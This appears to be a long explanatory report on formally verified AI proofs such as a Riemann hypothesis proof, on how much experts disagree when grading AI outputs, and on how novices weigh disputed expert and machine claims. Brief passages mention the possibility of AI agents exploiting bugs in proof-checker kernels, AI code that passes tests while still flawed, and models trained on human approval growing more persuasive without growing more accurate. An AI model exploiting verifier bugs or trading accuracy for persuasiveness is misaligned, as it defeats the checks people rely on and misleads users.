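In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that this worry became pressing in 2026. Breitner, who works on Lean, had seen very few serious kernel bugs in earlier years. Then AI models became good at finding them, and people discovered a short burst of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless instructed to.

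Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. A bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others, although programmers could misread the same rule and make the same mistake. Breitner's con-leche offers stronger protection because it comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as nearly all of mathematics does. The guarantee also covers possible flaws in Lean's logic, which a second program following the same logic would not detect.

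After these checks, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could contain a mistake only if several separate programs had missed it, including one that has itself been proved reliable. No group of referees could provide similar assurance for a proof this long.

### AI proofs that people can read

Even an old and famous problem can have an AI solution that people can follow. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) single out OpenAI's unit-distance disproof and Anthropic's earlier work on the density of the zeta function's zeros as AI results that improved understanding and that other mathematicians went on to use. Alpöge expects the argument in the prose draft on the Riemann hypothesis to become much simpler, so the draft's length may reflect the haste of a first version more than the difficulty of the theorem.

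### What OpenAI formalised in October

Only some of the papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean proofs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced formal versions of "many of the proofs", without giving a number, and promised to add more. Outside counts differ because they measure different things. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a complete Lean certificate for 42% of the 372 problems, or about 156. Buzzard estimated that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which may not cover the whole result.

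The rest relied on weaker checks. In its notes on the release, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". It withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error that a proof checker would have caught. By 10 October it had also repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for mathematics at this level.

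The difference matters because so many attempts fail. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and failed on more than 3,600. If an informal check wrongly passed 1% of those failures, about 36 false results would enter the collection, roughly one for every ten real ones. Requiring a formal proof of the right statement would exclude them all.

Errors can also spread from one paper to another. The collection includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A mistake in either result would leave a gap in the main proof, even if a referee found no errors in the main proof itself.

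### When the formal and informal versions differ

A Lean proof can be valid without proving the main theorem of the paper it comes with. Buzzard counted 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. A reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

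Avigad and colleagues add that many of OpenAI's papers differ from their paired formal proofs in subtle or significant ways. If the statements differ, the checker has confirmed a different theorem from the one in the paper. If the statements match but the arguments differ, the theorem is true, but the paper's argument may still contain an error, which matters to anyone who wants to use the method on another problem.

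How hard it is to compare statements depends mostly on how many of the definitions people have already vetted. One of OpenAI's October results, soon superseded by the Riemann hypothesis, is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. By contrast, at the time of Buzzard's post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

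An even larger case is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. Xena reports that Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

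That is better evidence than it may sound, because if an error in a definition removed a real group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. But a definition loose enough to let in groups that don't belong would make the theorem easier to prove, as happened when 1 counted as prime. Someone still has to read the 5,600 lines, though that is far less work than reading the proof.

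### Truth, understanding and value

Many mathematicians accept these results but are unhappy with them. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally not only certified theorems but also contained ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and reuse. A proof also gives readers a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on anyone's word, because in principle they can go through the proof themselves.

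In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but considers this basically an appeal to authority. By his standard, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. His teachers used to challenge his claims even when they already knew the answer, because mathematicians come to understand why something is true by answering a sceptic. Lean can do the sceptic's checking perfectly well, but someone who only reads its result does not gain that understanding.

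The objection about authority seems weaker than the one about ideas. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and run con-leche on it in a few minutes, without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or the volunteers. They still have to trust software and hardware, but reading a 250,000-page proof would require them to trust their own attention for decades. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already rely on one another for tools from outside their own fields. By Friedman's standard, mathematicians therefore don't know many of the theorems they use.

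The missing ideas are a loss, at least for now. According to Maier, nobody can explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from beginning to end. Sutherland called the announcement a day for celebration, but also told Scientific American that there was much work to do to understand the details (reproduced in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026). People can still do that work later, knowing that the argument holds.

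| Result | Status before the formal proof | Can people follow a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Proved by people in the 1990s | Yes, the human proof |
| Densest packing of equal balls in eight dimensions | Proved by Maryna Viazovska in 2016 | Yes, the human proof |
| Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations that blow up | Open | Mostly not |
| Riemann hypothesis | Open | Not yet |

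The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced solutions that break down in finite time, with both a written proof and a formal proof in Lean. Avigad and colleagues find the written proof mostly incomprehensible but see little doubt that the result is correct. The formal proof gave mathematicians a reason to accept the result that they could not have gotten by reading the written one.

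Avigad and colleagues think a formal proof of an established theorem has to do more than confirm it. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean to verify Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody seriously doubted, and they expect the code to have little lasting use. Buzzard is continuing his own formalisation of a more modern proof. In sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal balls together as densely as possible, the company Math, Inc. produced a formal proof before a team already working on one had finished. The team found that cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than starting again with AI help under their own direction. Avigad and colleagues want libraries that people can build on, and they fear that rushing to formalise everything could discourage good research and damage the norms it depends on.

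A proof that nobody understands can still be useful. Thousands of published results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption. Without needing to understand why the hypothesis is true, volunteers have already combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors.

Other complaints concern how AI companies behave. In June 2026 an interdisciplinary group published the Leiden Declaration, whose guidelines for AI in mathematics include following open science and affirming that authors are human. De Toffoli and Duede report that many people think the companies have ignored such guidelines. Friedman objects that people called OpenAI's problems solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians had studied the papers. These are reasons to want the companies to publish differently, but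 they don't cast doubt on a theorem that has passed the checks.

### Software and claims about the world

Proof checkers can also verify software if someone can write an exact specification of what the program should do. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) prepared specifications and proofs for 500 real programming tasks from a standard test of AI coding. When Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the tasks, about a quarter of its solutions that passed every hidden test still contained a flaw, which formal checking could expose by finding an input the code handled incorrectly. Giving the model a correct specification raised the share of tasks it solved from 85.0% to 95.1%.

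When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Those that failed usually described only part of the required behaviour.

In one of the tasks, a plotting program was cutting off the tops of some histograms, and the fix had to calculate a box that contained every point. The correct specification also requires the box to be tight, with a point touching each side. Without that condition, code that drew a huge box around a tiny histogram would pass the formal check.

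Even a good specification leaves other things to check. Ma and colleagues verified only the code that a fix changed. Their proofs relied on assumptions about the existing functions that this code called, which they tested on many inputs but did not prove. The proof checkers also worked on a version of the code written in their own languages or with added annotations, so the researchers had to test whether that version matched the Python that people would run.

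The hospital engineer could use the same approach to prove that her scheduling software never books a surgeon into two theatres at once. The proof would be far more convincing than a trial on last month's lists, because it would cover every possible list. But it would not show that the lists were accurate, that operations would finish on time or that staff could keep up with the schedule.

Most claims in science and medicine depend on facts of this kind. A doctor needs blood or urine measurements to say that a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. A proof checker could confirm that the recorded numbers meet the official definition, or that a researcher calculated an average correctly. It could not determine whether a nurse had mislabelled the sample, or whether the scan caused the injury. Someone could add those facts as axioms, but the checker would accept whatever followed from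 them, even if they were false.

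## How much experts disagree about AI outputs, and why

Experts such as doctors, editors and scientists, rather than proof checkers, judge most AI outputs, and a second expert often disagrees with the first. Developers treat these judgments as ground truth when they train and test models, so it matters how often experts disagree and about what.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high just because both raters pass most items. Suppose two editors check the same 100 AI-written summaries and each passes 90 of them. They both pass 82, both reject 2 and split on the other 16, so they agree on 84%. But if each had passed 90 at random without reading any, they would have agreed on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

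Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the best-known agreement coefficient, a measure of how often raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for anything worse. The editors' kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each had passed only 50 summaries and they had still agreed on 84%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. The low figure points to a real weakness, which is that the editors hardly agree on which summaries are bad. At least one editor rejected 18 of the summaries, but both rejected only 2.

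Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) shows how far alpha can fall below raw agreement. Three experts answered multiple-choice questions about each of 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. At least two of the three chose the same option 92% of the time, but alpha was only 0.34.

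The 92% figure is weak evidence of agreement because at least two of any three people must agree on a question with two options, and they would agree by chance 78% of the time if there were three equally popular options. The researchers thought alpha was too sensitive to single answers, so they switched to the average share of answer pairs that match, which is easier to interpret but doesn't correct for chance.

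### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. These included up to three official human reviews of each paper, and reviews of the same manuscripts by three AI systems built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI systems could open the figures, supplementary files and code, and could search the web, except for sites that might contain the published paper or its official reviews.

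The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. A scientist from the paper's field decided whether each one was correct, and graded the correct ones as significant, marginally significant or not significant. For criticisms in the top two grades, the scientist also decided whether they came with enough evidence. The work took 469 hours. The scientists could tell which reviews AI had written, which may have influenced their judgments.

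The best-rated human reviewer of each paper was correct in 92% of criticisms, compared with 86% for GPT-5.2, 84% for Claude and 82% for Gemini. But the AI systems' correct criticisms were more often significant. GPT-5.2 had 60% of its criticisms pass all three tests, compared with 48% for the best-rated human. The other two systems' shares were not statistically different from the human reviewer's. Each AI system could make at most five criticisms, while people could add as many small points as they liked, which probably lowered the human percentage.

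About a quarter of the AI criticisms made points that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. The AI systems also repeated one another more often than human reviewers did. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two AI reviews of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviews.

To measure agreement, a second scientist judged 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Kilem Gwet's AC1 coefficient, which was 0.82 for the same verdicts.

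AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Kappa's estimate is the agreement expected if raters gave every verdict at random in their usual proportions, so it is high when one verdict dominates. AC1's estimate is based on the assumption that raters guess only on some items, and it falls when one verdict dominates. With two possible verdicts, it equals 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items to which raters give one of the verdicts. For the two editors, the estimate is 0.18, so their AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or 0.80, compared with a kappa of 0.11.

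Both coefficients are correct, but they suit different purposes. The two scientists both accepted 743 criticisms as correct, both rejected 36 and disagreed on 129. AC1 is high because they agreed on most of the list. Kappa is low because both scientists rejected only 22% of the 165 criticisms that at least one of them rejected. Kappa, at 0.28, is therefore more useful for judging whether experts can identify bad criticisms.

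The scientists agreed least about significance, giving the same grade to 60% of the criticisms that both thought correct. Kim and colleagues then had three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the same set.

| Who graded significance | Same grade | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two scientists | 60% | 0.44 |
| A scientist and an AI model | 54% to 65% | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| Two AI models | 85% to 89% | 0.83 to 0.88 |

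Kim and colleagues say they have no direct evidence on whether the models' shared standard for what matters in a paper is nearer the truth than the scientists'. The instructions could explain some of the difference between the two groups. All three models were instructed in the same long prompt to call a criticism significant if fixing it would genuinely improve the paper, and the prompt listed typical examples. The scientists had a short definition and no training session.

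The models also seem to have given about 85% of the criticisms the same grade, presumably "significant". This can be inferred from the published figures because AC1's estimate of chance agreement depends only on how evenly raters use the grades. Cohen's kappa for two models would then be roughly 0.5, compared with 0.31 for two scientists, though rounding in the published figures makes the models' kappa imprecise. The models probably do agree more than the scientists, but the gap is much smaller than the AC1 figures suggest.

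The pattern shows that a second or third AI model's verdict adds less new information than it appears to, at least when all the models follow the same prompt. Although a model agrees with scientists about as often as they agree with each other, it may not be able to stand in for one. Two scientists might differ over a judgement call, while a model might differ from both because it misread the paper.

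### News, medicine and professional work

Experts also disagree when checking facts, even though this sounds more objective than grading significance. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), fact-checkers decided whether claims from AI answers about the news were true. They saw the whole answer and its date, and could look for outside evidence. Their agreement on about 300 claims, measured by alpha, was 0.39.

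Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could accept the same evidence but differ over whether it supports "most". The experts agreed more, with an alpha of 0.72, on whether an answer was politically neutral. A flowchart of detailed rules guided that decision, even though it sounds like a matter of opinion. Experts who follow the same rules can agree and still be wrong, and Wilde and colleagues accept that reasonable people would draw some of the lines differently.

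In medicine, the largest set of verdicts comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, in which physicians mark whether an AI answer meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases, and kappa is about 0.36.

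A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians caused little of this disagreement. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement. Differences between criteria explained another 16%. The rest depended on the particular answer and criterion, on how a particular physician reacted to them, or on chance.

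Psychiatrists agreed much less. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three of them to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. On one of the eight qualities rated, the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict (alpha was −0.20). They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage.

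Experts disagree even when they have plenty of time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of professional work, experts from 44 occupations compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71% of the time. They were judging which piece was better, not whether either was correct. Among that year's models, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so an expert's choice between their work could depend on how much she valued each quality.

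### Wrong answers in the answer key

Exams for AI systems avoid some of these problems because each question has an official answer, but an expert wrote that answer and other experts may dispute it. Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in 2023. Specialists who had not seen the official answers matched them 65% of the time. Discounting clear mistakes that the specialists recognised once they saw the answers raises the figure to 74%.

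Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of very hard questions, had more serious problems. In July 2025, an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong (cited in *HLE-Verified*, 2026). *HLE-Verified* checked and revised the exam but still had to leave some questions in a disputed set.

In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 exam questions. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of them. Three others described imaginary universes too loosely to have a single answer. All 99 were text-only and needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may not hold for the rest of the exam.

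Answer keys can be wrong even for easy exams. Before testing models on statistics, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked every multiple-choice question that no model or only one model had answered "correctly". It found two errors in the key to a high-school exam, including an answer that listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. This check takes little work, but it would miss a wrong answer in the key that most models also gave.

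### Why experts disagree, and what helps

A low coefficient doesn't reveal why experts disagree, and the remedy depends on the cause.

**Some questions are unclear.** A separate group of physicians had labelled some HealthBench conversations by the source of any uncertainty. Physicians split on 28% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13% where there was no uncertainty. For example, a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient is pregnant may assume she isn't, while a colleague may want the AI system to ask. Supplying the missing facts or rewriting the question would help, but most of the disagreement would remain, because these labels accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Clearer instructions can also help. When Wilde and colleagues refined their guidelines for classifying news sources, alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.82.

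Experts can disagree because they apply different standards. In interviews, Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible views of good care. One view prioritized immediate safety, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. More careful rating would not resolve this disagreement.

Kim and colleagues describe a smaller disagreement over standards, concerning a paper on a distant galaxy. A reviewer had criticised the paper's calculation of a jet's power but misidentified the formula it used. One scientist marked the criticism incorrect because of this error, while another accepted it because the broader concern was sound. Agreeing beforehand on whether to accept a criticism that gets a detail wrong would settle cases like this. For the psychiatrists, such a rule would overrule someone's professional judgement, so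 it may be better to report their ratings separately.

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them lacks knowledge that another has. In the study by Kim and colleagues, an AI reviewer criticized a particle-physics paper for not giving enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A specialist explained that teams at CERN keep those details internally and nobody expects them to appear in the paper. A scientist from another field might well have accepted the criticism. The remedy is to find a rater who knows the field, or to give the rater the document that settles the point. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialties, but they had to guess those specialties from the cases each physician had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

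**Carelessness.** Experts skip lines and misread questions, and a second look often corrects these mistakes. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had marked false and human experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One claim was that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

Experts sometimes disagree because the field itself is uncertain. Nobody yet knows, for example, whether the mouse-like virus causes breast cancer. A larger panel would measure the spread of opinion more precisely, but only new evidence can settle the question. Until then, a grader can record how opinion is divided instead of forcing a single answer.

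This kind of uncertainty did not raise disagreement in HealthBench. Physicians disagreed on 13.4% of cases in which the only doubt was about the medicine itself, almost exactly the rate for cases with no doubt. They were judging whether an answer met a criterion, and they can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty without agreeing on the underlying question. Test writers may also avoid unsettled topics. *Position* (2026) compared 1,135 grading criteria in a successor, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines. The guidelines contradicted 28 of the criteria and noted a lack of consensus or evidence for only 9.

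Discussion between raters works best when one of them knows or has noticed something the other hasn't. In another review, an AI system claimed that a study of air pollution had ignored a known bias in its data. The scientist judging the claim pointed to the lines and the equation where the paper corrects for the bias, which should settle the matter. In GPQA, about a quarter of the specialists' mismatches with the answer key were mistakes they recognised on seeing the answer, which gives a rough idea of how much such corrections can achieve.

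Discussion does less to resolve a difference in standards, and the more senior or more confident rater may simply win. Discussion also makes the final agreement weaker evidence, because the verdicts are no longer independent. The First Proof referees, for example, rarely split over an AI proof, but they could consult one another as they worked. Raters can keep most of the benefit of discussion if they write down their own verdicts first, as the experts for *NewsBench* did before a senior colleague settled the disputed items.

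### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that two experts answer yes-or-no questions that have right answers, that each is right with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions on which they agree is

a = p² + (1 − p)².

If they do better than chance, solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

On these assumptions, agreement on 75% of questions implies that each expert is right about 85% of the time. Both are right on 73% of questions and both are wrong on 2%, so when they agree they are wrong only about 3% of the time, which makes a second opinion very valuable.

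The calculation fails when experts make the same errors. Suppose that 10% of the questions mislead both experts, and that on the rest they make independent mistakes and are right five times out of six. They still agree on 75% of the questions, but each is right only 75% of the time. When they agree, they are now wrong 17% of the time instead of 3%, and their verdicts alone would not show the difference.

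The same result is possible without a shared misconception. If half of the questions are so easy that both experts always get them right, and the other half are so hard that both guess, they will again agree on 75% and be right on 75%. Questions nearly always vary in difficulty, so the 85% estimate is usually too high.

When two experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 25% of questions, their average error rate is at least 12.5%, whether or not their mistakes are independent. Their average accuracy is therefore at most 87.5%, but agreeing on the other 75% doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because they could both be wrong on all of those questions.

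All of this assumes that there is a right answer. There may not be one for the psychiatrists' ratings or GDPval's preferences, in which case the formula has nothing to estimate.

### Effects on training and benchmarks

Developers often deal with disagreement by taking a majority vote or an average. This works well when experts make mistakes independently. For example, if three such experts are each right 85% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. But if 10% of the questions mislead every expert, the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many experts vote, and a model trained on their verdicts will learn the same mistakes.

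Averaging scores from experts who apply different standards can also favour a reply that none of them thinks is best. Suppose one psychiatrist gives five points to a reply that sends a suicidal user straight to emergency services and one point to a reply that keeps him talking. A colleague gives the opposite scores, so both replies average three. A third reply, which mentions a hotline and then asks a vague question, gets four points from one psychiatrist and three from the other. It has the highest average, 3.5, although neither psychiatrist thinks it is the best. Training on these averages would push the model towards replies like the third.

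Jafari and colleagues warn that such averages can produce behaviour that makes no therapeutic sense, and suggest training methods that preserve the disagreement. A developer might sometimes want a compromise, but should at least know that the average is one. The choice of experts also matters more than it used to, because around a thousand well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialised task.

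Disagreement limits how high a model can score on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, without reproducing wrong official answers. If 16 of 99 official answers are wrong, a physicist who answers every question correctly scores at most 84%. A model that scores 90% has probably reproduced some of the errors, perhaps because the questions and answers were in its training data. Near the limit, a better model can score lower than a worse one.

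Tests that use expert verdicts have a similar limit. If two experts are each right 85% of the time, make independent mistakes and agree on 75% of items, a grader that was never wrong would still agree with each of them on only 85%. This helps to interpret a result in *MeditronFO* (2026), in which an AI grader matched HealthBench physicians' verdicts slightly better than the physicians matched one another's (0.698 versus 0.672, on a scale that gives both verdicts equal weight). A grader with better judgement than a typical physician would produce that result, but so would one that had only learned to predict the most common verdict.

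Disagreement can also hide the effect a study is trying to measure. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared AI systems with and without added instructions for a task in cancer research. On average, the experts rated the systems with added instructions 0.39 points higher. But the two experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, and the researchers treated the result as exploratory.

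### Harder tasks and stronger models

The available data only partly support the idea that experts will disagree more about AI outputs if those outputs are becoming harder to judge.

Experts disagree more about borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75% of the time overall but 48% of the time on atypia, a borderline diagnosis. In a related study, pathologists who saw the same atypia case twice repeated the diagnosis 53% of the time. HealthBench shows a similar pattern for AI answers. Physicians split on under 2% of the cases with nearly unanimous approval and on 38.5% of those with the lowest approval. Some of this difference arises because the physicians' own votes define which answers are borderline, but a weaker effect remained after Borgohain and Mariathas adjusted for that.

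If this pattern holds, disagreement need not keep rising as models improve. Experts might agree that an early model's answers are bad, disagree about its successor's mediocre answers, and agree again once the answers are clearly good. But they might also agree because the remaining errors are too subtle for any of them to notice, and the agreement coefficient would be just as high.

Comparisons between sources of work are no clearer. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues agreed on the significance grade for 59% of AI-written criticisms and 60% of human-written ones. Kappa was lower for the AI-written ones, at 0.22 against 0.34, while AC1 was almost the same. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), two AI judges looked for failures in the reasoning of several models. They disagreed on at least one point in 30% of their assessments for Llama 3.3,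 an older model, 29% for the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.5% for GPT-5.4. These rates show no simple trend with model strength. They also measure disagreement between AI judges, not people, and one of the judges was itself a Claude model.

Giving the same reviewers answers from weaker and stronger models would show whether they miss more of the stronger models' errors. If the reviewers judged independently, the same test would also show whether experts disagree more about the stronger models' answers.

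## What to believe when experts disagree about a machine's claim

An AI system reports an abnormality on a patient's scan. One specialist believes the report, and another thinks the scan is normal. The patient can't read scans or work out whether he is ill from how often specialists disagree, so he has to decide whom to believe.

Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem, a name from Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* Goldman wanted novices to look for signs of which expert is more reliable, since settling the disputed question themselves would take much of the experts' training. When an AI system is involved, the patient can also ask whether to believe the machine over either doctor.

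### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) reviews all five and doubts that any of them helps where a novice most needs help.

Goldman's novice can notice which expert answers the other's objections better, even if she can't follow the details. Levy replies that a well-prepared debater will always seem more convincing than a genuine expert who debates badly. This evidence is even weaker when one party is an AI system. A language model can answer an objection in seconds, on whichever side the user asks for, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Arguments still help a novice when they depend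 on something she can look up. For example, anyone who opened Guth's paper could see that it didn't contain the theorem ChatGPT had quoted from it.

Credentials show that people qualified to judge an expert have approved of him, but in long disputes experts on both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with the people who cast doubt on climate science. A benchmark score is an AI system's equivalent of a degree, and the official answers used to calculate it may be wrong. A degree also lets people assume skills that nobody tested. This is reasonable for a qualified radiologist, who can surely count the ribs in an X-ray, but less so for AI models. The models in *Humanity's First Exam* solved hard mathematics problems but had trouble counting objects in pictures.

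An outsider can easily list each side's interests but will find it hard to weigh them. Climate contrarians accuse scientists of saying whatever brings in grants, and Levy concedes that many scientists depend on grants and care about prestige. He thinks a lobbyist's incentives are worse, but that an outsider would struggle to show it. An AI system has no salary or career, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, counts in its favour. But the company that sells it has plenty to gain, and training on users' approval can bias a system's answers much as money biases a consultant's. The doctors in the dispute have interests too. One may fear that the system will replace her, and the other may have persuaded the hospital to buy it.

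The remaining individual test is the track record, meaning how often an expert has been right before. It works for simple cases, such as choosing between two mechanics, though Levy points out that working brake pads show that the mechanic can fit them, not that the old ones needed replacing. In harder cases, experts disagree about what happened, so a novice can't score their predictions. For example, one study linked the recession that began in 2008 to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another linked it to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, but there is also evidence that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession.

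Track records are the one kind of evidence that is often better for an AI system than for a person. A tester can run a system on ten thousand old scans with known biopsy results in an afternoon, while a radiologist would need far longer to read as many. But the record applies to only one version of the system, which the developer may replace within months. It also covers only questions with known answers, so a good record is indirect evidence about claims that people can't check.

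### How much a count of supporters is worth

That leaves the agreement of other experts, which seems the easiest evidence to use. If nine specialists accept the AI system's reading and three reject it, whether the patient should go with the nine depends on how much they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each of n experts estimates some quantity, such as the size of a tumour. Their errors all have the same variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has variance

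σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the n experts are worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation r between experts' errors is 0, all n opinions count in full, and if r is 1 they count as one. Nine opinions with r = 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent opinions. Adding more supporters barely helps, because m, the number of independent opinions they count as, can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Three dissenters with r = 0.1 count as 2.5 independent opinions, which is more than the 1.8 from the nine experts they disagree with.

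The formula is exact for averages of equally accurate estimates but only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts. It uses the correlation between experts' errors, not between their opinions. Astronomers agree that Jupiter has moons because each can see the moons, so their agreement is no reason to discount their views. An outsider can see only that experts agree and has to find out why.

Levy thinks this is much harder than people assume, because good science depends on scientists relying on one another. Hundreds of people may co-author a single paper, and none of them can repeat all the others' work. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and would rightly doubt a result of her own that contradicted it. The healthy amount of reliance varies between fields, and only an insider can tell when it has gone too far. Contrarians exploit this difficulty by calling a consensus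 groupthink.

An outsider can at least ask whether each supporter of a machine's claim examined the output or only heard that others had. According to Sutherland's published log, several checkers written by different programmers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026. By contrast, nine radiologists who all saw the AI system's marking before they read the scan probably share some of its errors. Agreement among several AI models may also be weaker evidence than their number suggests, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

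People seem to handle such counts badly even when someone does the counting for them. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Compared with the others, these participants saw less agreement among the experts and distinguished less clearly between issues on which the panel largely agreed and issues on which it was split. *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment in the United States in which even modest dissent among scientists lowered support for environmental policies. Neither experiment involved AI, but a news story that quotes one mathematician who accepts an AI proof and one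 who doubts it would probably leave readers thinking that mathematicians are divided, even if it also gave the numbers.

### Levy's case against the whole approach

Goldman offered his five kinds of evidence as an answer to the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that novices have no good reasons of their own for trusting an expert. On that view, novices who trust the right expert are merely lucky. Levy thinks Goldman failed. To use the evidence properly, a novice would need expertise to judge whether a field's experts are independent enough, whether their funding distorts their work, or whether a past success is relevant.

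Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field judges a question in another, as when a physicist makes claims about epidemics. Such judgments are unreliable, and a novice who decides between two epidemiologists is in a worse position than the physicist.

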